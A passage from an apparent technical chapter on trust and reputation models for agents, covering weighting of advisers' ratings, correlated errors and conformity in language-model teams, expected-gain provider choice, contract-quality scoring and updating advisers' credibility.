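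References give a new customer useful information right away. In a simulation with 100 providers and 500 consumers, agents that relied on direct experience needed more than 100 interactions to choose reasonably well, and even then they gained less than agents with references had gained after five. All the simulated customers gave honest ratings, which probably made the references more useful than they would be in a real market.

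FIRE combines the four sources in a weighted average. Each source's weight is its reliability multiplied by a coefficient the owner sets. The coefficient matters most for references, because a provider picks excellent ratings to show, these ratings agree with one another, and FIRE counts agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose the buyer's own record of North gives a trust of 0.4 with reliability 0.5, and North's references give 0.9 with reliability 0.8 (illustrative values). With equal coefficients, the combined trust is 0.71. If the owner sets the coefficient for references to a quarter of the one for the buyer's own record, the combined trust drops to 0.54.

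### Fuzzy ratings with capped weights

Hnativ and Ludwig, in *Evaluation of Trust in an eCommerce Multi-agent System using Fuzzy Reasoning*, cap the weight of each source. They divide witnesses into three groups: those the client trusts, identifiable strangers, and anonymous witnesses, who might be partners or competitors of the company they rate. The table shows how the weight grows with the number of ratings $n$.

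| Source | Formula | Weight of one rating | Highest weight | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dealings | $\sqrt[3]{n}/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Trusted witnesses | $\sqrt[3]{n}/2 - 0.15$ | 0.35 | 1 | 12 |
| Identified strangers | $\sqrt[3]{n}/3 - 0.2$ | 0.13 | 0.8 | 27 |
| Anonymous witnesses | $\sqrt{n}/12$ | 0.08 | 0.5 | 36 |
| References from the provider | $\sqrt[3]{n}/4 - 0.2$ | 0.05 | 0.3 | 8 |

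A single direct dealing therefore outweighs any number of references. It doesn't outweigh ten ratings from trusted witnesses, which have a weight of 0.93.

Clients rate a service in words, as low, moderate or high, with modifiers such as "slightly" or "extremely", and the system converts each phrase into a fuzzy set. Ratings more than 180 days old count half as much as newer ones, though the user can change both numbers. Hnativ and Ludwig chose a single drop in weight over a gradual decline because a company could exploit a gradual decline by posting fresh praise of itself every day, but the single drop means that a rating loses half its weight overnight.

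In one worked example, a client is looking for a stockbroker and has never dealt with the candidate, Company1. The database holds eleven ratings of Company1. Four come from trusted witnesses, who all chose "very high", three from identified strangers, two from anonymous witnesses, and two from references. The formulas give the trusted witnesses 56% of the total weight and the references 10%. Company1's trust value is 0.706 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the system labels "pretty high". The reliability of this evaluation is 0.442, labelled "not very reliable", because there are so few ratings. The case study follows the calculation for one set of ratings and does not test whether companies with high scores went on to serve their clients well.

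### What an average hides

Company1 has two references: a "very high" one and a "very low" one from 279 days ago. The system gives the older reference half weight and combines them into a value of 0.279, which is mildly positive and matches neither reference.

Castelfranchi, Falcone and Pezzulo compare two doctors to illustrate the problem. Everyone rates the first as middling, while some people rate the second as excellent and others as bad. If, for example, four patients give the first doctor 0.5 each and give the second 1, 1, 0 and 0, both average 0.5, but only the first doctor's next patient should expect middling treatment. The second doctor may be excellent with children and bad with the elderly, in which case the reason for the split is more useful than the average.

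FIRE's measure of deviation does distinguish the doctors, giving the first a value of 1 and the second 0.5 on its scale from −1 to 1. But FIRE uses this value only to set the weight of a source and the overall reliability, so the trust value still doesn't show that opinion is divided. In a fuzzy system, divided opinion can produce two peaks in the output, as contradictory rules do, and the agent can detect them if it checks before defuzzification.

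The weighted mean of 0.618 for South lies between A's rating and B's, but the buyer cannot tell from it why C's rating is twice B's. South may have improved since B last used it, or B and C may have ordered different kinds of goods. If the buyer asks for dates and order details, it may find that only one of the ratings is relevant to its own order.

### Witnesses with something to gain

An adviser may also have an interest in the provider's success or failure. REGRET estimates this from social relations. It takes the strength of cooperation and competition between the witness, the provider and the evaluating agent, and applies fuzzy rules such as:

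> IF cooperation between witness and provider is high THEN credibility is very low.

A witness that cooperates with the provider gets very low credibility because partners will probably praise each other. A witness in strong competition with either the provider or the evaluating agent also gets very low credibility. A witness that cooperates with the evaluating agent, or has no relation to either side, gets high or very high credibility. Sabater wrote these rules by hand from common sense and deliberately made most of them pessimistic.

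If C turned out to be a close partner of South, the buyer might cut C's credibility from 0.3 to 0.1, and South's weighted mean would fall from 0.618 to 0.58. The same rules would have flagged the dishonest courier from the first section because it competed with the two firms it slandered.

REGRET's rules do not depend on what the witness said. Praise from a competitor goes against the competitor's interest, so it is stronger evidence than the same praise from a partner, but REGRET discounts both. An owner could correct this by adding the witness's rating as another condition in the rules.

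In REGRET, an agent uses these rules when it has too few earlier reports from a witness to compare with its own experience. Once it has enough, it relies mainly on the witness's past accuracy. The rules also require a map of who cooperates with whom, and Huynh and colleagues object that REGRET includes no explanation of how an agent could build one.

### Shared evidence counted twice

Even unbiased advisers may be reporting the same event. Suppose C has never dealt with South and has only heard about A's good delivery last week. The buyer then counts that delivery twice. Without C's rating, the weighted mean falls from 0.618 to 0.78/1.4 = 0.557.

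REGRET tries to avoid this by treating agents that interact often as one source. It draws a network of the agents that have dealt with the provider and looks for separate clusters. In each cluster, it asks only the agents whose removal would split the cluster or, if there are none, the best-connected agent. This also means fewer queries: in Sabater's example, it reduces ten possible witnesses to three. But frequent contact is only a rough sign of shared evidence. Agents that trade with each other every day may have had separate dealings with South, while agents that have never met may have read the same review.

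The cost of overlap is easy to calculate. Suppose each of $N$ advisers is right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between their successes and failures is $\rho$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

$N$ advisers provide only as much information as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, three advisers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 2.

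Weighting advisers by credibility doesn't correct for errors they share, because the weights depend only on how often each adviser is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect of shared errors in panels of language models. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, 22 points below the benchmark for independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the figure to only 72.2%. Across four sets of questions, the best stable method of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the benchmark, and on three of the sets the best single judge did better than every combining method. Mixing models from different families would have helped little, since pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

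### What a rating means to different agents

Hnativ and Ludwig argue that words are less ambiguous than numbers. Two equally satisfied clients may give different scores because one saves the top mark for exceptional cases, but both would call themselves very satisfied. However, a client can also reserve "extremely high" for exceptional cases. Words help only if the agents use roughly the same membership functions. An agent that applies "good" from 0.6 upwards will mislead one that applies it from 0.8.

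Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths point out in *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation* that a trust value also depends on the adviser's priorities. If South has delivered nine of ten orders on time but the goods were sound in only five, an adviser that weights punctuality and quality equally will report 0.7. A buyer that considers only quality needs the figure 0.5, which it cannot work out from the 0.7.

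In their model, witnesses therefore send summaries instead of trust values. A summary contains the number of dealings, how recent they were, and the proportions of positive and negative results for success, timeliness, cost and quality. The buyer can then apply its own priorities. Some subjectivity remains, because a result counts as positive if it met the witness's expectations. A summary also reveals more about the witness's business than a single number would.

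Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths want to give more weight to witnesses with recent and extensive experience, but their printed formula gives them less. Its recency term is the age of the witness's median dealing divided by the current time. At time 1,000, a witness whose median dealing was at time 900 gets 0.1, while one whose median dealing was at time 100 gets 0.9. The experience term divides by the number of dealings behind the recommendation, so it is largest for the witness with the fewest dealings.

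Their simulations had 50 agents, half of them malicious. In most cases, choosing providers by trust gave more successes than choosing by cost. Adding reports from witnesses helped in some populations but not in others, and the researchers had not yet found out which conditions made the difference.

### Reasons to withhold an opinion

FIRE assumes that agents will share what they know, which Huynh and colleagues admit is a strong assumption for self-interested agents. A customer that gives a reference reveals its opinion of the provider, which may retaliate if that opinion is bad. Answering questions also takes time, and a customer that has found an excellent supplier may not want competitors to use up the supplier's capacity.

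Missing opinions can bias the average. Suppose six of South's customers are satisfied and four are not, but three of the four stay silent because they fear retaliation. The buyer hears from seven customers, and 86% of them are satisfied, although the true share is 60%. Credibility weights cannot correct this, since all seven told the truth.

Agents can be encouraged to share ratings by making a rating a standard term of every contract or by paying for reports. Huynh and colleagues describe a payment scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which agents that report incorrectly gradually lose money and honest ones do not. However, the scheme covers only reports of 0 or 1, and its guarantee may not hold for graded opinions such as 0.75, which fuzzy methods use.

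### Teams of language models

Language models that answer the same question can treat one another as advisers. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), the agents rate one another on five levels from "very bad" to "very good" and pass on gossip. They are told that gossip with a higher credibility level is more trustworthy. The labels resemble those of a fuzzy system, but the language model determines what "good" means and how much the gossip should change a rating.

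Other teams use explicit weights. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weight for an agent that chooses among $K$ answers and is right with probability $x$. Solved for the weight, its rule is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better agent counts more than three times as much, whereas weights proportional to accuracy would give it only a third more. An agent that is right half the time gets zero weight. The rule needs accurate estimates of how often each agent is right, and it cannot account for errors that the agents share.

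*Σ-Mem* learns its weights from past results on similar tasks. On six sets of new questions, its weighted vote was right about 61% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for the best single model. It also records which models tend to be right or wrong together. When a central model chose among the answers, adding this record improved accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to 3.1 points.

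All these methods work best when each model forms its own opinion, but language models often change their answers to match others. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models identical wrong answers from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of cases.

Meaningless group labels changed that rate. When the experimenters told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from Group Blue in 16.4% of cases and one from "Group Green" in only 4.2%. The colours had nothing to do with who was right, so the lower rate doesn't reflect better judgement. Averaged over three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of cases, and this rose to 21.4% when a lone dissenter from the other group gave the correct answer. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the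 basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects.

Conformity does more harm when models follow wrong majorities more readily than correct ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found this pattern in four models, which answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. The models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6% of cases when the peers were divided and in 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

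Part of this gap may come from the questions, because those a model first got wrong were probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, and reasons might have helped a model see its mistake. Being asked a second time also has an effect, since the models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure. The models differed greatly in how often unanimous wrong peers misled them. Gemma-2-9B was misled in 18.4% of the cases where it had been right, and Qwen2.5-7B in 95.5%. These models are small, and earlier research reviewed in *CONCAT* (2026) found that larger models conform less, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

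Titles such as "team leader" made the models more likely to choose the titled peer's answer, whether or not it was correct. When one peer in a divided group had a title, the models abandoned correct answers more often (20.6% against 15.6%) and corrected wrong ones slightly less often. If an agent shows a language model each adviser's credibility as a label, the effect may be similar, so it is safer to apply the weights in a separate calculation.

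Agents that discuss a question repeatedly can conform to a wrong answer and become confident in it. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven connected agents discussed whether spiders approach people. Four began with the right answer, at a confidence of about 0.6. After three rounds the group had settled on the wrong answer, and an agent that had changed sides reported a confidence of 0.80. This would look like strong agreement among seven advisers to a buyer that saw only the final answers.

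*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that voting has the same weakness if agents can see one another's votes. The buyer should therefore question A, B and C separately and keep their first answers, even if it later lets them discuss South. If the buyer is itself a language model, it should also record its own view before reading theirs. Qu and colleagues also advise checking the answers instead of only combining them, which the buyer could do by asking for delivery records or placing a small trial order with South.

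## Choosing a partner and reviewing what it delivered

The buyer's trust estimate is 0.667 for North, based on its own ten dealings, and 0.618 for South, based on three advisers weighted by credibility. On trust alone it would order from North, but the two providers charge different prices, so it also has to decide how much a better chance of success is worth.

### Trust, price and risk

Suppose that a successful delivery is worth 20 to the buyer and a failed one nothing, and that the buyer pays in advance, 10 to North or 8 to South (illustrative figures). With a chance of success $p$, a value $v$ and a price $c$, the expected gain is $pv-c$:

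$$\text{North: } 0.667\times 20-10=3.3, \qquad \text{South: } 0.618\times 20-8=4.4.$$

The buyer should choose South, although it trusts South less. South's lower price saves 2, while North's better chance of success is worth only about 1. Reliability would matter more on a bigger order. If success were worth 50 and prices stayed the same, North would be the better choice, with 23.3 against 22.9.

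An order is profitable on average only if $p$ is above $c/v$, which is 0.5 for North and 0.4 for South. The right threshold therefore depends on the deal as well as the provider. It also rises with the damage a failure would cause. If a missing delivery would halt production and cost the buyer another 10, North would need a trust of 0.667, which is exactly its current trust, and South would need 0.6.

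A difference of 1 in expected gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the buyer's estimates. The estimate for North has a standard deviation of 0.13, which corresponds to 2.6 in expected gain, and the estimate for South rests entirely on hearsay.

The calculation also multiplies trust by money, which makes sense only if trust can be read as a calibrated probability. South's 0.618 can be read that way only if each adviser's rating is the share of its dealings with South that went well, and if the advisers and the buyer agree on what counts as going well.

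The output of a fuzzy system need not behave this way. South has a higher expected gain than North only if its trust is above 0.567. Using the same report from adviser A alone, the fuzzy methods described earlier gave South trust values from 0.50 to 0.63. With the centroid result of 0.51, South's expected gain would be 2.2, so the buyer would order from North. With the Takagi-Sugeno-Kang result of 0.62, it would be 4.4, so the buyer would order from South.

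An owner who wants to keep the fuzzy rules can calibrate their output. If providers with an output near 0.51 have succeeded in 65% of past deals, the buyer can use 0.65 as the probability of success in its calculation. This requires a long record of outputs and results. The alternative is to let fuzzy rules make the whole decision, taking price into account.

### Fuzzy rules for the decision itself

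Griffiths and colleagues take this second route. In their system, one set of rules produces a trust value, and another combines it with the cost and quality that each provider advertises. Cost and quality are labelled low, medium or high. The second set of rules produces a rating between 0 and 1, labelled reject, low, medium or high. One rule gives a high rating to a highly trusted provider that advertises very high quality at a medium cost. The agent defuzzifies the ratings and picks the provider with the highest one.

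After the deal, the agent records whether the actual cost and quality matched what the provider advertised. A provider that exaggerates may win one order, but its cost and quality scores will then fall, which will lower its trust value.

Such rules are convenient for an owner who cannot say how much money an extra unit of quality is worth, but they lose detail. If prices of 8 and 10 both count fully as "medium", the price difference that decided the choice between North and South has no effect.

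An agent can still choose a candidate labelled "reject", because that label lies on the same scale as the others. When a second rule also applies, defuzzification blends the two conclusions into a low but usable rating. The agent then picks the candidate with the highest rating, so if every candidate is bad, it deals with the least bad one. An owner who wants to exclude rejected candidates has to test for rejection before defuzzification or set a minimum rating.

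*PATROL-F* (2005), a master's thesis at the American University of Beirut, covers trust among hosts, which are computers that provide services to one another. Hosts do not deal with any host whose trust level is below a lower threshold, and they treat any host above an upper threshold as reliable. They use fuzzy rules to decide about those in between. Other fuzzy components rate how important a transaction is and how well it turned out.

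With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 (illustrative), North and South would both fall in the middle zone. The owner could then write a rule such as:

> IF trust is medium AND importance is low THEN order.

Under this rule, the buyer might order printer paper from either provider, but not a part its factory depends on. The clear cases need little computation, and the agent can explain them in a sentence.

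The zone still has sharp borders, however, and fixed borders can be wrong for a particular deal. If a delivery worth 20 costs 15, the buyer needs a trust of 0.75 to break even. A provider with a trust of 0.72 would be above the upper threshold, so the buyer would accept a deal that loses money on average. The owner could avoid this by calculating the thresholds from the price and value of each order.

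### Negotiating limits and contract terms

So far the prices and terms have been fixed. When they are negotiable, Ramchurn and colleagues use trust to choose whom to negotiate with, to limit what the buyer will accept, and to decide what the contract must spell out.

To choose a partner, the buyer computes a trust value for each term of the planned contract and averages these values, weighting each term by its importance to the order. Suppose that North has a trust of 0.7 for delivery dates and 0.95 for quality, while South has 0.8 for both (illustrative values). With equal weights, North averages 0.825 and South 0.8. For an urgent order, the buyer might give the date a weight of 0.9, which would lower North's average to 0.725 and leave South's at 0.8. The ranking ignores price, which is reasonable because nobody has made an offer yet.

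The buyer then adjusts its negotiating limits. It starts with the range of values it would accept, and uses the provider's record to predict the range the provider is likely to deliver for each promise. It keeps only the promises whose whole predicted range is acceptable.

For example, the buyer may accept delivery from day 1 to day 7. If North usually delivers up to two days late, a promise of day 7 could mean day 9, so the buyer should agree to nothing later than day 5. This narrower range leaves fewer offers to discuss, and the buyer can plan its other work around the likely date instead of the promised one. The buyer has nothing to negotiate with a provider whose results vary so widely that no promise is safe.

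This assumes that North would be just as late on a five-day promise as on a seven-day one, but a tighter deadline may well lead to longer delays. The predicted range also describes North's average result, so a buyer that cannot accept any delivery after day 7 needs a wider margin than the method gives.

Trust also affects the length of the contract. Ramchurn and colleagues express the buyer's unwritten expectations as rules. In one of their examples, a customer who pays £100 for a high-quality telecommunications line also expects protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a line with traffic. If the customer's trust in the provider on price and quality is above a threshold, the customer leaves the protection out of the contract. Otherwise, the customer adds it as an explicit term. Similarly, a buyer that doubts a product's quality may insist on a recognised safety mark.

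A new provider faces long negotiations, which become shorter as its record improves. Shorter negotiations carry a risk, because a provider can be reliable about everything in the contract and still not know what the buyer left out. A trustworthy seller from another country may omit the gift wrapping because nobody mentioned it. Dropping a term is therefore safer when the provider has met that expectation before than when it has only kept other promises.

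### Public reputation and private thresholds

Recent work on AI agents treats the decision less as a yes-or-no choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for agents that hand tasks to other agents or to people. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets for a given task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous task.

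They also define trust as a degree of belief that the other agent can do the task as intended. It is clearer to keep this belief separate from the threshold, which is the level of belief the buyer requires. The buyer's belief that North will deliver may stay at 0.667 over a series of similar orders, while the threshold rises and falls with the stakes.

How much trust a task requires depends strongly on whether anyone can undo the result and how easily the delegating agent can check the work. An agent can correct a draft email but cannot recall one it has sent. If a program can verify a mathematical proof, it hardly matters who wrote it, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or extensive supervision.

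A little-trusted agent can still get work under this framework, but with a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight. As trust in it grows, it gains more freedom. A small trial order with South would fit this pattern. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only easy tasks, so a string of small successes does not justify removing the cap.

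The framework searches for Pareto-optimal choices, meaning no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. This rules out a provider that is both more expensive and less reliable than a rival. Pareto optimality doesn't determine the choice between North and South, because North is more trusted and South is cheaper. The buyer still needs a way to weigh trust against price, and the expected-gain formula provides one.

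Tomašev and colleagues also note that negotiating, drawing up contracts and checking results take time and computation, so an agent may do better to skip most of the procedure for small, routine tasks. In the example, South's advantage over North is only 1. If the three advisers' reports cost the buyer more than that, it would have done better to order from North without asking them.

Under the proposed framework, the parties to larger tasks should agree in advance on how to verify the result, the penalty for failure, and which backup provider takes over. The contract should also protect the provider, for instance by compensating it if the buyer cancels. The proposal includes no experiments to show how well its parts work together.

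### When knowing whom to trust did not help

An accurate estimate helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* measured how far language models do so. Five agents, one of which secretly wanted the talks to fail, negotiated over a project such as a drone delivery service. A deal had to settle five issues with four options each, and it needed four of the five votes. The same five agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and every game had at least seven possible deals that all four honest agents could accept.

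After each game, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness in one of three ways. Some reported good and bad observations to a program that calculated a Beta estimate. Others used a fixed list of behaviours, such as casting the deciding vote against a deal, and the rest chose their own criteria. Only these scores carried over to the next game.

In the main version of the game, with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, the saboteur received the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The Beta estimate was the most dependable of the three methods across models. But showing the agents these scores did not significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal. Agreement improved only when the agents also received instructions on how to use trust in proposals and votes.

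In the clearest test, agents with instructions received the trust scores that uninstructed agents had formed. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement for one model, Grok-4.1-Fast, in the version with a single hard bargainer. Without trust scores, that share was 45.5%.

| How the agents scored trust | Scores only | Same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta estimate | 35.5% | 66.0% |
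| Fixed list of behaviours | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Their own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The instructions account for at most part of the gain. With the same instructions and a fixed score of 0.5 for everyone, agreement was 49.0%. With random scores it was 55.5%, and the rise from the original 45.5% could be due to chance.

In games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of the failures among agents based on Gemini-2.5-Flash that had trust scores followed the same pattern. An honest agent proposed a deal that all the honest agents could accept, but a hard bargainer held out for more and voted no together with the saboteur. A deal could survive one rejection but not two. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's predictable "no" made its own vote decisive.

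Gemini's trust judgments were often more accurate than Grok's, but it gained less from them. In the version with two hard bargainers, the instructions made no significant difference to Gemini's results. The study concentrated on these two models because they had room to improve, whereas two other reasoning models reached agreement in over 94% of games without any trust scores. The finding therefore concerns particular models facing a single saboteur, and training might remove the weakness. In the meantime, a designer can use an explicit rule to turn trust into a decision, as the expected-gain formula does for the buyer.

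### Scoring the delivery

Suppose the buyer follows the formula and orders from South. When the goods arrive, the buyer has to turn the outcome into a number it can compare with the advisers' opinions.

Chang, Hussain and Dillon (2005), in *CCCI Metrics for the Measurement of Quality of e-Service*, score each term of the contract on three measures. Commitment is how fully the provider kept the term. Clarity is how clearly the contract stated it. Influence is how much the term matters to the overall judgement. Each runs from 0 to 5, with a separate code for terms to ignore. If $m_i$, $k_i$ and $f_i$ are the commitment, clarity and influence of term $i$, the quality score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

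$$Q=\frac{\sum_i m_i k_i f_i}{\sum_i 5\,k_i f_i}.$$

A provider's score is the points it earns divided by the points a perfect provider would earn under the same contract. In Chang and colleagues' example, a warehouse company promises a customer 6,000 square feet for two months. Its commitment is rated 4 for the space and 3 for the period. Both terms are very clear, with a clarity of 5, and their influences are 5 and 4. The company earns 100 of 125 points for the space (4 × 5 × 5) and 60 of 100 for the period (3 × 5 × 4), so its score is 160/225, or 0.71.

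South's delivery might look like this (illustrative scores):

| Term | Commitment | Clarity | Influence | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Condition of the goods | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| Packaging | 3 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The total is 100 of 250 points, a score of 0.4. The buyer cares about the packaging as much as the date, but the contract barely described the packaging, so it counts for only a fifth as much as the date.

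Taking clarity into account protects a provider from blame for ambiguous terms, but it also gives the provider a reason to leave terms ambiguous if it may break them. If the delivery date had been as vague as the packaging, with a clarity of 1, the same late delivery would have scored 80/150, or 0.53. In the version of the method for a central rating service, the service drops a term if the two sides disagree about how clear it was. A provider that has broken a promise can therefore remove that term from the score by disputing its clarity. One defence is to have both sides rate the clarity of each term before the work starts, though some ambiguities come to light only later.

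Schmidt and colleagues keep the three measures but replace the multiplication with fuzzy rules, which produce a quality value for each term. The agent then takes the plain average of these values. An owner can use the rules to express policies that the formula doesn't allow, such as that a breach of a very important term outweighs everything else about that term. The owner may also rewrite the rules before each deal to fit the contract.

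The formula gives an unimportant term a small weight, but the fuzzy version uses influence only as an input to its rules and then takes a plain average. If the rules assign "medium" quality to any term with low influence, a contract with many trivial terms will score close to medium however badly the provider handled the important term. Rewriting the rules for each contract also makes it harder to compare two providers' scores.

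Both versions assume that the parties agreed on the terms. *Subjective Quality Assessments in Virtual Environments* (Rajabian Tabesh, Hussain and colleagues, 2010) adapts the method to expectations that only the customer knows. In its example, Mary and Jack stay at the same hotel and receive the same service. Mary expected six things, including a city tour and international food, got four of them, and rates the hotel 4 out of 6. Jack expected only two, got both, and rates it 6. The hotel deserves a 6 from both if it is judged on what it had agreed to provide.

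### Adjusting the advisers' credibility

The buyer now uses South's 0.4 to update its opinion of the advisers. In Schmidt and colleagues' design, an adviser gains credibility if its opinion was within a set distance of the quality score and loses credibility otherwise. The losses are considerably larger than the gains. With a tolerance of 0.1, a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.15 (illustrative values), the results are:

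| Adviser | Opinion of South | Distance from 0.4 | Old credibility | New credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

If the buyer weights the same three opinions by the new credibilities, South's average falls from 0.618 to

$$\frac{0.45\times 0.7+0.85\times 0.45+0.15\times 0.9}{0.45+0.85+0.15}=0.574.$$

This alone would not change the buyer's choice, since South's expected gain would be 3.5 and North's is 3.3. But the buyer has now also received a delivery itself, so it can treat 0.574 as the base rate in Jøsang's formula and count the delivery as 0.4 of a success and 0.6 of a failure, which gives 0.516. If a delivery of quality 0.4 is worth 0.4 of a perfect one, South's expected gain drops to 2.3, and the buyer should place its next order with North.

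This calculation uses the bad delivery twice, once to reweight the advisers and once as direct evidence. With the old weights, trust in South would be 0.545 and its expected gain 2.9, so the buyer would choose North either way. If the two providers were closer, the buyer should keep the old weights for South and use the new ones only for advice about other providers.

### Honest advisers who lose credibility

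Adviser A has lost a quarter of its credibility, although it may have been completely truthful. In the earlier example, A reported two records, an old 0.4 and a recent 0.85, and the buyer calculated the opinion of 0.7 from them. The old record matched the delivery exactly, but A lost credibility because of the 0.7, which it never reported.

The buyer can reduce this unfairness by judging the records separately and lowering the penalty when the evidence is old or sparse. It could also wait for a few more deliveries to see whether 0.4 or 0.85 is typical of South.

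Differences in taste cause the same problem. If Jack advised Mary about the hotel, his honest rating would be a third of the scale above her own, and she would trust him less. Separate ratings for the room, the food and the tour, like the summaries Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths propose, would help. If he can give only an overall rating, she can compare his past ratings with her own experience. An adviser that is always too generous by the same amount is still useful, because she can subtract the difference.

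South may also have treated A better than it treated the buyer, perhaps because A is a large customer. A's opinion would then be true but a poor guide to what a small customer will get. The buyer should give that opinion less weight when it next considers South, without concluding that A's reports on other providers are unreliable. Keeping a separate credibility value for A on each provider or type of deal would avoid this error, but each value would rest on less evidence. The adjustment measures how well an adviser's opinions predict the buyer's own results, so the buyer should not pass a low value on to other agents as proof of dishonesty.

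Chance can do as much harm as any of these. Suppose that South's deliveries either succeed or fail completely, and that 70% succeed. An opinion of 0.7 is then exactly right, but each delivery scores either 0 or 1, so the adviser is never within 0.1 of the result and loses 0.15 every time. An adviser that exaggerates and reports 1 counts as accurate in 70% of cases and loses only 0.01 on average, so advisers do better under this rule if they overstate.

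De Finetti's penalty, the squared distance between belief and outcome, does not have this flaw. Averaged over many deliveries, it is 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for the report of 1. Even a perfectly informed adviser gets some penalty, so the buyer should compare advisers' penalties with one another rather than with zero.

For graded results, the tolerance has to fit the provider's normal variation. If South's quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, an adviser that reports South's true average will be within 0.1 of a delivery only about half the time. With a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.15, an adviser gains credibility in the long run only if more than three-quarters of its reports are within the tolerance, which here requires a tolerance of about 0.17.

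The same arithmetic keeps the credibility value from settling at an adviser's accuracy. The value drifts up towards 1 for an adviser that is right 80% of the time and down towards 0 for one that is right 70% of the time, although the two are nearly equally useful. Fixed steps also give an adviser's first report the same weight as its hundredth. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) offer a probabilistic alternative to fixed steps in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*. Even the simple Beta estimate makes the steps shrink as evidence accumulates. An adviser with 5 accurate reports out of 8 has a credibility of 0.6, which one error lowers to 0.545. With 59 out of 98, its credibility is also 0.6, but one error lowers it only to 0.594.

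### Why errors may deserve the larger step

An honest adviser can be wrong in many ways, but the heavy penalty is justified mainly because a dishonest adviser does not lie all the time. It can report truthfully when it has nothing to gain from lying, and lie about the deals that matter. If the reward and the penalty were both 0.05, an adviser could lie in every second report and keep its credibility indefinitely. With a penalty of 0.15, it loses 0.1 for each pair of reports, so its credibility falls from 0.8 to zero after eight pairs.

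Bayes' rule shows when the larger step is right. Suppose, for illustration, that honest advisers are accurate in 95% of their reports and dishonest ones in 50%. An accurate report multiplies the odds that an adviser is honest by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and an inaccurate one multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. It therefore takes between three and four accurate reports to offset one inaccurate report, close to the ratio of three to one in the example.

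If tastes differ or deliveries vary a lot, honest advisers might be accurate in only 60% of their reports and dishonest ones in 40%. An accurate report then multiplies the odds that an adviser is honest by 1.5, and an error divides them by 1.5, so the reward for accuracy and the penalty for error should be equal. A heavy penalty therefore suits markets where the contract is precise and results are steady, but in a market for hotel rooms or logo designs it would mostly drive out honest advisers.

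The steps should also depend on what is at stake. If every accurate report earns the same 0.05, an adviser can build up credibility with reports on cheap orders and then use it to lie about an expensive one. The buyer can prevent this by scaling the reward to the value of the order.

The buyer reviews only the providers it uses, so it discovers false praise sooner or later but usually misses false warnings. No choice of step sizes helps with reports that the buyer never tests. The courier in the first section told customers that its rivals lose parcels. A customer that believes this never orders from the rivals and never finds out that they are reliable, so the courier keeps its credibility. To test a warning, the buyer has to place an occasional small order with a provider an adviser has warned it about.

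## Judging newcomers, and how newcomers earn credibility

Suppose a third provider, East, joins the market and charges 10 per order, the same as North (all numbers for East are illustrative). Neither the buyer nor advisers A, B and C have ever dealt with East, so the buyer has to decide whether East is worth an order without a record to score or any reports to weigh.

### Starting values and trial orders

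The simplest solution is to give every newcomer a default trust value. The Beta estimate starts every provider at 0.5, and the simulated buyers in Aref's thesis start with trust at the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible values. If a successful delivery is worth 20, East's expected gain at a trust of 0.5 is 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0, compared with 3.3 for North. A buyer that always chooses the highest expected gain will never order from East, so East's trust will stay at 0.5 however good its service is.

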